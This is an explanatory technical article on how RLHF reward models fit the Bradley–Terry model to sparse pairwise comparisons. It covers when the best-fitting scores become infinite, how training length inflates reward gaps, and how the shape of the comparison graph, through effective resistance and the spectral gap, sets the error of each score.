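# Sparse pairwise comparisons and the reliability of learned reward estimates

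## How pairwise votes become reward scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how good people would find the response. Language model developers fit it to pairwise comparisons, which are judgements of which of two responses is better. They then use the rewards to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

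Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. But a comparison shows only which answer is preferred, not by how much, so a statistical model has to estimate the reward scores. This works well when every response has been compared with many others. When comparisons are few or unevenly spread, the estimated reward of a rarely compared response can be badly wrong, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone.

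### The Bradley–Terry model

Give each response i a reward r_i. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Elo ratings in chess follow the same curve in a different unit. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of reward equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A reward gap of 5 is about 870 Elo points, roughly the difference between a good club player and the best in the world. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this conversion to relate their reward model's scores to their chat assistants'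 Elo ratings.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model before Elo, in a paper that scholars date to 1928 or 1929. According to the statistician Mark Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He tried his method on the New York tournament of 1924, but hardly anyone followed it up. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, from taste testing; in one of their examples, two judges compare roast pork from hogs on different diets. In these older papers, each item has a positive strength, and i beats j with probability equal to i's share of their combined strength. The reward is the logarithm of that strength. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to judge differences between items on the logarithmic scale.

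Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry curve. Every response has a fixed true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two responses, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution leads instead to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two models usually give very similar fits.

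To estimate the rewards, let w_ij be the number of times i beat j. If the judgements are independent, the log-likelihood of the results is

ℓ(r) = Σ w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j),

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of rewards that makes ℓ as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives a condition that is easy to read:

total wins of i = Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j),

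where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. The fit adjusts the rewards until every response has as many expected wins as it actually won.

Adding the same constant c to every reward changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the likelihood, because each term of ℓ contains only a difference, and (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between rewards but not their overall level. Statisticians set the level by convention, usually by making the rewards sum to zero, while Zermelo made his strengths add up to 100. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other rewards. For language models, judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for each prompt without changing any predicted result.

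### From comparisons to a trained policy

A language model can produce more responses than anyone could list, so a separate free number for each is of no use. Developers instead take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that returns one number, r_θ(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)),

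where y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood again, averaged over the n comparisons and with its sign reversed. At each comparison the loss pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives to the observed result. A surprising result pushes hard. An expected one still pushes a little.

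All responses share the parameters θ, which is the important difference from rating chess players. In the simplest case, which Liu, Shi and Sun work through, the network turns each pair of prompt and response into a fixed list of features (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the winner's and loser's features. Comparing two responses therefore changes the reward of every other response with similar features, including responses no judge has seen.

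Training the policy comes next. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of those with high rewards. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point. This divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and τ sets the price of moving it. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), dispenses with the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective satisfies

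r(x, y) = τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt,

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π_ref(y|x) the probability it had at the start. The constant cancels in any comparison within a prompt, so a developer can put this expression into the loss above and fit the policy directly. DPO is still maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, with the rewards hidden inside the policy.

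### Who does the comparing

In 2022, the typical judge was a paid crowdworker. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with a language model and choose between two responses at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

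In openly documented projects of 2025 and 2026, language models do most of the preference labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections and trained on a curated 26 million. Human annotators, who could use search engines and run code, produced a set of "gold" labels. Language models then produced "silver" labels for further pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. These two steps together yielded about a million pairs, and the rest were filtered and labelled automatically. The resulting reward models use the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and the largest outscored all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks.

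Some comparisons now have no judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a mixture of two kinds of pair. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a language model judges half of the pairs, and in the other half a response from the fairly strong model Qwen 3 32B automatically counts as better than one from a much smaller model. The Olmo developers had first tried to improve their data by having better models write the responses. This didn't help, probably because both responses in a pair were then too good to differ much, so they looked for pairs with more contrast. Such pairs help a learner find out which response is better, but it can learn very little from them about how much better, because the outcome is decided in advance.

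The same October 2026 study shows that a large dataset can contain very few comparisons on a particular subject. Across 260,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the brand that the model later favours is named three times in winning responses and once in losing ones. Preference training can still shift brand choices. Tulu 3, an older open model, learned from pairs that GPT-4o had rated, and its choices moved towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). The preferences therefore carried over to a subject with almost no direct comparisons, though the interval is wide and indirect associations elsewhere in the data may have contributed.

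Developers also reuse reward models from other projects. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses no new human labels. It takes prompts from an older dataset by Bai and colleagues and scores the policy's responses with an off-the-shelf Skywork reward model.

### The comparison graph

The reliability of a reward depends on which responses judges compared with each other, and how often. A comparison graph represents this with a node for each response and an edge between any two that were compared, weighted by the number of comparisons.

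Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives a small real example, a taste test of four variants of one product. The variants can be treated as four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D. Tasters compared A with B 140 times, A with C 54 times, A with D 57 times, B with C 63 times and B with D 58 times. No taster compared C with D, so a graph of the comparisons has a line between every pair except that one.

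The logarithms of Bradley's fitted strengths, shifted to sum to zero, give rewards of 0.92 for B, 0.10 for C, −0.37 for D and −0.65 for A. C's reward is 0.47 higher than D's, which implies a 62% chance that C would beat D, although the two were never compared. This estimate comes from the paths that connect them through A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a path, so the odds of C against D equal the odds of C against B times the odds of B against D. From the raw counts, the path through B gives C a 61% chance and the path through A gives 64%, and the fit reconciles these into a single estimate.

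Votes can place two items on the same reward scale only if a path of comparisons connects them. If the comparison graph falls into two pieces with no edge between them, adding a constant to every reward in one piece doesn't change the likelihood. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, therefore require a connected graph for the rewards to have a definite meaning relative to one another.

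### Two meanings of overconfidence

People call a reward overconfident for two different reasons, and a cure for one need not touch the other.

The estimate may be too extreme. Suppose judges would prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true gap of 1 between their reward scores, but the fitted gap is 3. The reward model then predicts a 95% preference, and a policy trained on it optimizes for an advantage three times its true size.

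An estimate may also be reasonable while its error bar is missing or too small. In the taste test, the standard large-sample formula gives B's lead over A as 1.57, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 1.92. C's lead over D is 0.47, with an interval from −0.09 to 1.03, so D might well be better. Neither estimate is extreme, but anyone who has only the four rewards will rank C above D as confidently as B above A. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, identifies this as the fundamental weakness of Elo's system, which treats all ratings as equally precise. An ordinary reward model has the same weakness because it returns only one number per response. Pulling all its rewards towards the average would make them less extreme but would not add error bars.

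Good average performance does not rule out either fault. Bai and colleagues checked how often the higher-scored response won in held-out comparisons. A reward model trained on helpfulness data predicted these frequencies very well, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was, if anything, slightly underconfident. But this check mostly reflects the kinds of response that are common in the dataset, so scores for a few rarely compared kinds could be far off without noticeably changing the average.

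If a fifth response, E, were added to the taste-test graph and won its only comparison, against D, its maximum likelihood estimate would have no finite value, though a neural network would still return an ordinary-looking number. Cases like E are rare on public chatbot leaderboards. Sun, Shen and Ton cite one with 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In the data used to train reward models, however, a response is typically compared only once, with one other response.

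## When the best-fitting score is infinite

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses an example with three responses to show how badly one rare comparison can go wrong. The responses, X, Y and Z, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare X with Y 1,000 times and X with Z once.

The thousand comparisons between X and Y measure their gap well. X should win about 731 of them, which gives a fitted gap of log(731/269), or 1.00, with a standard error of 0.07. The true gap between X and Z is also 1, but Z's reward appears in only one term of the log-likelihood. If X wins their comparison, which happens 73% of the time, that term is log σ(r_X − r_Z). It keeps rising as the gap grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is plus infinity. If Z wins, which happens 27% of the time, the estimate is minus infinity, and a policy trained on these rewards would learn to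 choose Z even though X is better. The thousand comparisons between X and Y don't help, because none of them includes Z.

The evidence behind the infinite estimate here is very weak. If X wins, the likelihood is 1 for an infinite gap, 0.73 for the true gap and 0.5 for no gap. The result therefore favours an infinite gap over no gap by only two to one. Maximum likelihood selects the gap with the highest likelihood, however small its advantage over other gaps.

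### Why a larger dataset may not help

If the probability of choosing each pair for comparison stays fixed, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the true rewards as comparisons accumulate. Theorem 2.2 of Zhu and colleagues covers datasets where a rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which, with probability at least 0.09, the estimate's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any constant.

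The proof uses X, Y and Z again. Each of the n comparisons is between X and Z with probability 1/n, and otherwise between X and Y. Exactly one comparison is between X and Z with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and Z wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. When both happen, which has probability above 0.09, the fitted model assigns zero probability to X beating Z. Since X would win 73% of future comparisons with Z, the expected loss is infinite.

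This bound is conservative because it counts only the case where X and Z meet once and Z wins. The loss is also infinite if X wins every meeting. For large n, the number of meetings follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and adding up the cases gives an infinite gap in 51% of datasets. In another 37%, X never meets Z, and the remaining 12% produce a finite estimate.

The theorem describes a worst case, with a different problem for each n. Its practical importance depends on what the extra data contain. More votes on the same few chatbots would soon include enough comparisons with Z. But preference datasets for reward models mostly grow by adding new prompts and new responses, so the number of comparisons per response hardly rises. Zhu and colleagues intend their example as a small model of this situation, in which there are about as many unknowns as observations. They note that with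 more than three responses, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can be made close to 1.

### Ford's condition

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford published the exact condition for a finite estimate. It uses a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. The maximum likelihood estimate is finite and unique (once the rewards sum to zero) exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Equivalently, for any division of the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit both Zermelo and Ford with the proof.

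To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that one group has met the rest and has never lost to them. Adding a positive constant c to every reward in the group doesn't change the likelihood of comparisons inside the group or among the rest. But in every comparison between the group and the rest, the winner's lead grows by c, so the likelihood rises. Any set of rewards can be improved this way, so no maximum exists. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives Ford's version of the argument, which doubles the strength of every member of the group, equivalent to adding log 2, or about 0.69, to each reward. If the group has never met the rest, the comparison graph is disconnected, so the estimate isn't unique.

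The condition is also sufficient. If the highest and lowest of m rewards differ by D, some two neighbours in the sorted list must differ by at least D/(m − 1). When the graph is strongly connected, some response below this gap has beaten one above it, and that comparison contributes at most −D/(m − 1) to the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood therefore falls without bound as D grows, so the best fit has a finite D. This fit is unique up to adding the same constant to every reward, because the log-likelihood curves downwards in every other direction.

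When the condition fails, the fitted probability can be 0, 1 or undetermined even for pairs that were never compared. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out the fitted probability for every pair. If paths of wins lead both ways between two responses, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only from one response to the other, the first has a fitted probability of 1 of beating the second. If no path leads either way, any probability fits equally well.

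The taste-test newcomer E won its only comparison, against D. The rewards of A, B, C and D stay as they were, but E has a fitted 100% chance of beating B, the clear favourite, because a path of wins leads from E through D to B and none leads back to E. If another newcomer, F, beats A in its only comparison, the data don't determine whether E or F is better.

Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, suggest analysing the two groups separately when the condition fails. That is sensible for a taste test, but a reward model has to score every response it receives. Butler and Whelan observe that when ordinary fitting software reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates don't exist. Training a neural network normally gives no such warning, because developers choose the number of steps in advance.

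### The same problem in logistic regression

The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression in which each comparison of i with j has the feature +1 for i, −1 for j and 0 for every other response. The coefficients are the rewards. Statisticians have long known that logistic regression has no finite estimate when the data are separable. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, set out the possible cases, which have simple meanings for comparisons:

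- The data are completely separated if one can give every response a number so that each winner has a higher number than the loser. This happens when the results contain no cycles, so that a single ranking explains all of them.
- They are quasi-completely separated if this works only when some winners and losers share a number. X, Y and Z are an example: X and Y have beaten each other, so they must share a number, while Z can have a different one.
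- They overlap if the only way to avoid placing a loser above a winner is to give every response the same number.

Albert and Anderson proved that a finite estimate exists only when the data overlap. For a connected comparison graph, this is the same as Ford's condition. In any separating assignment, the responses with the highest number have never lost to the rest. Conversely, if some group has never lost to the rest, assigning 1 to its members and 0 to all other responses separates the data.

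Data for a reward model can also be separable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this happens when some choice of weights scores every winner above its loser. Candès and Sur analyse normally distributed features in large datasets. When the features are unrelated to the outcome, a finite estimate almost certainly exists if there are more than two observations per parameter, and almost certainly doesn't if there are fewer. Predictive features make separation easier, so they require more observations. By this rule, a linear reward on LLaMA's 4,096 features would need at least 8,192 comparisons to have a finite estimate. This is only a rough guide, since real features are not normally distributed.

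Developers usually train the whole network, which can have billions of parameters, on at most tens of millions of comparisons. Such a network may be able to score every winner above its loser unless judges disagree about the same pair, which can't happen for most pairs because they receive only one vote.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that all responses are equally good, so that every comparison is a coin toss, and that judges compare each response k times. A response wins every time with probability 2^(−k) and loses every time with the same probability, so its best-fitting reward is plus or minus infinity with probability 2 × 2^(−k). For k = 10 this is about 1 in 500, so 1,000 responses will include about two such cases on average, and the chance of having none is 14%. Optimizing a policy for the highest reward would quickly lead it to an undefeated response, even though that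 response is no better than the rest.

Each extra comparison per response halves the expected number of these cases, while doubling the number of responses doubles it. The number of comparisons needed per response therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of responses. To keep the expected number of cases below 0.05, judges need to compare each response 16 times when there are 1,000 responses and 26 times when there are a million.

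These figures assume that every response gets the same number of comparisons. If judges choose pairs at random and each response gets 10 comparisons only on average, about 13 of the 1,000 responses, rather than two, will have no wins or no losses. Some responses may get no comparisons at all. Avoiding this in a random graph also requires the average number of comparisons per response to grow with log m. Fang and colleagues report that recent proofs of the estimate's accuracy hold down to this rate, so there is little room to reduce the number of comparisons required for well-mixed random graphs.

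Differences in quality make infinite estimates more common. A response whose reward is 2 higher than its opponents' wins all of 10 comparisons 28% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher does so 62% of the time. The infinite estimate then correctly ranks the response above its opponents, but the size of the gap has no basis in the data.

Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, study tournaments in which every pair meets equally often and the number of players, m, grows. Each new player adds an unknown reward but also gives everyone else another opponent. Let M be the odds that the best player beats the worst. Even the worst player wins each game with probability at least 1/(1 + M), so the chance of losing to all m − 1 opponents is at most about e^(−m/M). The expected number of players without a win therefore approaches zero if M grows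 more slowly than m/log m. Simons and Yao assumed that M grows more slowly than the square root of m/log m, but Bong and Rinaldo show that growth slower than m/log m is enough. A round robin can therefore give a finite estimate even as the gap between the best and worst players widens.

Few datasets of responses resemble a round robin, but Bong and Rinaldo's main existence result covers any comparison graph. Each edge has weight n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij), where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j and p_ij is the true probability that i wins. The factor p(1 − p) is the Fisher information from one comparison, which is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.045 when the rewards differ by 3. The Laplacian of the graph is a matrix with each response's total edge weight on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. Its second-smallest eigenvalue is near zero when the graph is almost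 disconnected. If this eigenvalue is at least 2 log m, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√m.

This result accounts for both missing comparisons and lopsided ones, but its generality makes it conservative. For 1,000 equal responses, the condition requires at least 55 comparisons per response, however the pairs are chosen, and guarantees a failure rate of at most 6.3%. The coin-toss calculation puts the risk of a perfect or winless record at 6% with only about 15 comparisons per response. The theorem is also hard to apply beforehand because the weights depend on the unknown true rewards.

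A finite estimate can still be far off. With 10 comparisons each, about 20 of the 1,000 equal responses will win or lose exactly nine. If their opponents have average rewards, their fitted rewards will be about 2.2 (log 9) above or below the average.

### Training stops before infinity

Even when the best-fitting reward is infinite, the learned reward stays finite because training ends after a limited number of steps. Its size then depends largely on how long training runs.

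Suppose X wins its only comparison with Z, and let d be X's lead, starting from zero. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, d grows at the rate

dd/dt = 1 − σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^d and integrating gives

d + e^d = t + 1,

where t is training time, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. Once d is large, e^d dominates the left side, so d is close to log t.

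| Training time t | Fitted gap d | Predicted chance that X beats Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% |

All four rows come from the same single vote. The gap passes its true value of 1 at t = 2.7 and keeps growing, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training time. A response that wins nine of ten comparisons against one opponent levels off at a gap of 2.2. After t = 10.2, the response with a single win has the larger gap, although its record is much weaker evidence. If each comparison adds equally to the loss, ten straight wins widen the gap faster than one. The gap d then satisfies d + e^d = 10t + 1, so it equals the gap that a single win reaches after ten times as much training.

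Similarly, when gradient descent fits a logistic regression with many parameters to separable data, the size of the weights grows without limit while their direction settles. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove that the fully trained model has unbounded expected loss on new data. They also prove that stopping at the right moment avoids this, but that moment depends on the unknown true weights.

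Reward model developers have seen this in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT work, in which the reward model's loss on held-out comparisons could rise after a single pass through the data. In Zhu and colleagues' own simulation, with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, the ordinary maximum likelihood fit also got worse on new comparisons as training continued.

Very short training produces a different error. Zhu and colleagues show that a single gradient step from equal rewards makes each reward proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. In the three-response example, Y would typically have 269 wins and 731 losses, for a score of −462, while Z would score +1 or −1. Y and Z are equally good, but Y ends up far below Z because judges compared Y more often.

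## How the pattern of comparisons sets the error of each score

A finite estimate can be wrong by a little or a lot, depending on the comparison graph. The simplest graph has two responses and n comparisons between them, and the fitted gap is the logarithm of one response's wins divided by the other's. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, work out its variance for large n:

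variance ≈ (e^d + e^(−d) + 2)/n = 1/(n p(1 − p)),

where d is the true gap and p is the probability that the better response wins. The variance is therefore one divided by the Fisher information. For two equally good responses it is 4/n, so 10 comparisons give a standard error of 0.63 and 1,000 give 0.06. For a true gap of 3 it is about 22/n. Judges would need 5.5 times as many comparisons to measure that gap equally well, because nearly all their votes go the same way.

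With more than two responses, indirect comparisons also carry information. They combine with direct comparisons according to the rules of electrical circuits.

### From Fisher information to resistance

Let L be the graph Laplacian from the existence condition above, with edge weights c_ij = n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij). Take the three responses X, Y and Z again, but suppose that they are equally good and that judges compare X with Y 1,000 times and X with Z ten times. The weights are 250 and 2.5, and L is

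| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 252.5 | −250 | −2.5 |
| Y | −250 | 250 | 0 |
| Z | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Each row sums to zero because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

Now let s_i be the surplus wins of response i, meaning its actual wins minus the number that the true rewards predict. If the fitted reward of i ends up e_i above its true value, the predicted wins of i over j rise by about c_ij(e_i − e_j), since p(1 − p) is the slope of the win curve. The fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, so

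s_i ≈ Σ_j c_ij(e_i − e_j), or in matrix form s ≈ Le.

The same equation describes a network of resistors. The errors e are voltages, the surplus wins s are currents fed in from outside, and each weight c_ij is a conductance, the inverse of a resistance. A lucky win for i raises its own estimated reward most and those of its neighbours less.

Solving for the errors gives e ≈ L†s, where L† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts L on vectors that sum to zero. One vote between i and j has variance p(1 − p), and whatever it adds to the surplus of i it takes from the surplus of j. Adding up independent votes makes the covariance matrix of s equal to L. The covariance matrix of the errors is then L†LL† = L†, and

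variance of (r̂_i − r̂_j) ≈ (u_i − u_j)ᵀ L† (u_i − u_j) = R_ij,

where r̂ is the fitted reward and u_i is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j, the voltage difference between them when one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, points out that R_ij is also the Cramér–Rao lower bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. A cleverer unbiased method could not extract a more precise difference from the same comparisons.

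This result is familiar in the design of experiments. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, give the version for crop trials and clinical trials, where the items are treatments and the measurements are ordinary numbers. *Optimal Resistor Networks* (2022) mentions it as a reason to look for graphs with low average resistance.

### Resistors in series and in parallel

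For equally good responses, n comparisons act as a resistor of 4/n. Resistances in series add up. In parallel, the conductances add up.

The resistance is 0.004 between X and Y and 0.4 between X and Z. Judges never compared Y with Z, but the path through X connects them with a resistance of 0.404. The difference between their scores therefore has a standard error of 0.64, slightly more than the 0.63 for X and Z.

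Suppose judges now compare Y with Z ten times. X and Z are then connected by two parallel paths, a direct one with resistance 0.4 and one through Y with resistance 0.404. Their combined resistance is 0.201, which lowers the standard error from 0.63 to 0.45. Ten more direct comparisons between X and Z would have had almost exactly the same effect. A million more between X and Y would have almost no effect, because the resistance of that connection is already negligible. But extra comparisons never increase a resistance, a result known as Rayleigh's monotonicity law.

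The same rules apply to the taste test, which has real counts and unequal rewards. At the fitted rewards, the 140 comparisons between A and B have a conductance of 20.0, the path through C adds 6.3 and the path through D adds 5.8. The total of 32.0 gives a variance of 0.031 and a standard error of 0.18, which gives the interval of 1.22 to 1.92 for B's lead over A. C and D were never compared directly, and the standard error of the difference between their rewards is 0.287. It would have been 0.288 if the tasters had skipped all 140 comparisons between A and B, the most of any pair.

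The shape of the comparison graph can affect the error of each score more than the size of the dataset does. The following figures are for 100 equally good responses and about 4,950 comparisons, divided evenly among the chosen pairs.

| Pairs that judges compare | Comparisons per pair | Largest standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 | 0.28 |
| Every response with one reference response | 50 | 0.40 |
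| Each response with the next one in a line | 50 | 2.81 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, plus one pair across | 2 | 0.28 within a group, 1.47 across |

In the line, the errors of 99 links accumulate between the two ends. A single weak link joins the two groups, so every comparison between them depends on it.

### The spectral gap

If judges make only one comparison across the two groups, differences within a group keep their standard error of 0.28, but any difference across the groups has a resistance of at least 4 and so a standard error of at least 2. A 95% interval of plus or minus 4 around a difference of zero covers win probabilities from 2% to 98%, which is almost no information. Even this understates the error, because a single vote across the groups fails Ford's condition and makes the fitted gap between them infinite.

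The spectral gap, written λ₂, measures this kind of weakness for a whole graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, or equivalently the smallest possible value of

Σ c_ij(v_i − v_j)² / Σ v_i²

over all vectors v whose entries sum to zero, counting each pair once in the numerator. The numerator is twice the fall in the log-likelihood when someone moves the rewards away from the best fit by a small amount v. A small λ₂ therefore means that the data hardly resist some particular shift of the rewards.

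For the two groups, that shift raises the scores in one by 1 and lowers those in the other by 1. Only the comparison across the groups contributes to the numerator, which is 0.25 × 2² = 1. The denominator is 100, so λ₂ is about 0.01, compared with 25 if judges compare every pair once. The inverse of λ₂ is the expected total squared error along the weakest direction, which is about 100 for the two groups. Spread over 100 responses, that is an error of about 1 each, up in one group and down in the other, which agrees with a standard error of about 2 between the groups.

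λ₂ measures a total over all responses, so it provides little information about a particular pair. With m responses, the largest effective resistance is between 1/(mλ₂) and 2/λ₂. For the two groups, this range is 1 to 200, and the true value is 4.2.

### Error bounds by graph shape

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses the spectral gap to bound the total squared error for any connected graph. It proves that, with m responses and N comparisons in total, comparing every pair, or every response with one reference, achieves an error of order m²/N, the best possible. A sparse graph can do equally well if it is an expander, in which each response is compared with only a few others but no group is poorly connected to the rest. For a line, or for two dense groups with one edge between them, the bounds put the worst-case error between m³/N and m⁴/N.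 These two shapes had the largest errors in the paper's simulations.

The resistor calculation gives m³/N for both, the lower end of that range. Shah and colleagues conjectured that total resistance, rather than the spectral gap, sets the error. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved that the relative error scales with the square root of the resistance when judges compare each pair many times. In their clearest example, a long line of responses connects two dense groups. For this graph, an earlier bound by Negahban and colleagues grows as m^3.5, while the resistance bound grows as √m. With 100 responses, these factors are ten million and ten.

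But "many times" here means that the number of comparisons per pair must exceed the number of pairs in the graph, up to constants and logarithms. The method also fits the logarithm of the observed odds for each pair, which is infinite if one side won every time. Hendrickx and colleagues (2020) replace zero wins with half a win and weight each pair by its precision, which gives the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

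Chen extended the resistance analysis to maximum likelihood and to individual pairs. One result covers data in which judges compare only similar items. Suppose m responses are arranged in a line and each is compared with its r nearest neighbours on either side. Once r reaches about √m (100 for 10,000 responses), the score gap between the two ends is nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between neighbours, because so many parallel paths connect the ends. Chen's proof of this for maximum likelihood requires many votes. A method that fits overlapping parts of the line and then joins them requires far fewer. The general theorem also has a condition on the graph that is hard to check.

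### A bound for any comparison graph

In October 2026, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed that condition. Let κ be the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. If κ stays bounded and λ₂ grows faster than (log m)², then for large m the maximum likelihood estimate exists and satisfies

|(r̂_i − r̂_j) − (r_i − r_j)| ≤ C [ √(e^κ R_ij log m) + e^κ (log m)²/λ₂ ]

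for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − 1/m². C is a constant that doesn't depend on the graph.

The term with R_ij is the random error from the resistor calculation, with a logarithm included so that it covers all pairs at once. The term with λ₂ is a remainder that accounts for the bend in the win curve, which the resistor calculation treats as a straight line near the true rewards. This remainder depends on the whole graph because errors in other responses' rewards also affect the fit for i and j.

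Chen's proof follows a long sequence of small steps from the true rewards to the fitted ones, and the extra condition limits the accumulated error. Han and colleagues take a single large step, with an error determined by the resistances, and then bound the distance from there to the fitted rewards. Earlier theorems often also required all responses to have similar numbers of comparisons, but the new theorem does not.

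When no pair meets more than once and the graph is well connected, the resistance has a simple approximation. If d_i is the number of opponents of i, then for equally good responses

R_ij ≈ 4(1/d_i + 1/d_j).

Two responses with 100 opponents each have a standard error of 0.28 for their difference. If one has 100 opponents and the other has 5, the standard error is 0.92. Raising the first response's count to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.90, because the error depends mostly on the response with fewer opponents. The number of comparisons is therefore a good guide to a reward's reliability in a well-mixed dataset, but it can be badly misleading in a poorly connected one. For example, if every pair within each of two groups of 50 responses is compared once, and a single comparison links the groups, almost every response has 49 opponents. The approximation gives a standard error of 0.40 for the difference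 between any two of these, but the resistance formula gives more than 2 when the two are in different groups.

Han and colleagues also consider random designs in which each pair has its own probability of being chosen, the lowest of which is p_min. If m × p_min grows faster than (log m)², the largest error over all pairs approaches zero, however much more often judges compare the other pairs. For 10,000 responses, (log m)² is about 85. Leaving constants aside, the minimum rate alone should therefore give each response well over 85 opponents, whereas a random graph becomes connected at about 9. A small uniform share of random comparisons can thus keep the largest error low even when the rest of the comparisons are very uneven.

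The guarantee needs every pair to have some chance of meeting, which responses to different prompts normally don't have.

### Small errors that all point the same way

One might expect the remainder to be an artefact of the proof, at least for responses with thousands of comparisons. Han and colleagues show that it can be real, with an example they credit GPT-6 with finding. Two reference responses each meet every other response L times, and the others never meet each other. The references have true rewards of log 2 and −log 2, a gap of 1.39, and all the others have a reward of 0. For large m and L, the error in the fitted gap between the references is approximately

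3Z/√((m − 2)L) + 3/(4L),

where Z is a standard normal variable.

When m = 2,048 and L = 20, each reference takes part in 40,920 comparisons. Random error gives the fitted gap a standard error of only 0.015, as expected from the resistance, but the fitted gap is also too large by 0.038 on average. By this formula, a nominal 95% interval around the fitted gap would contain the true gap only 28% of the time.

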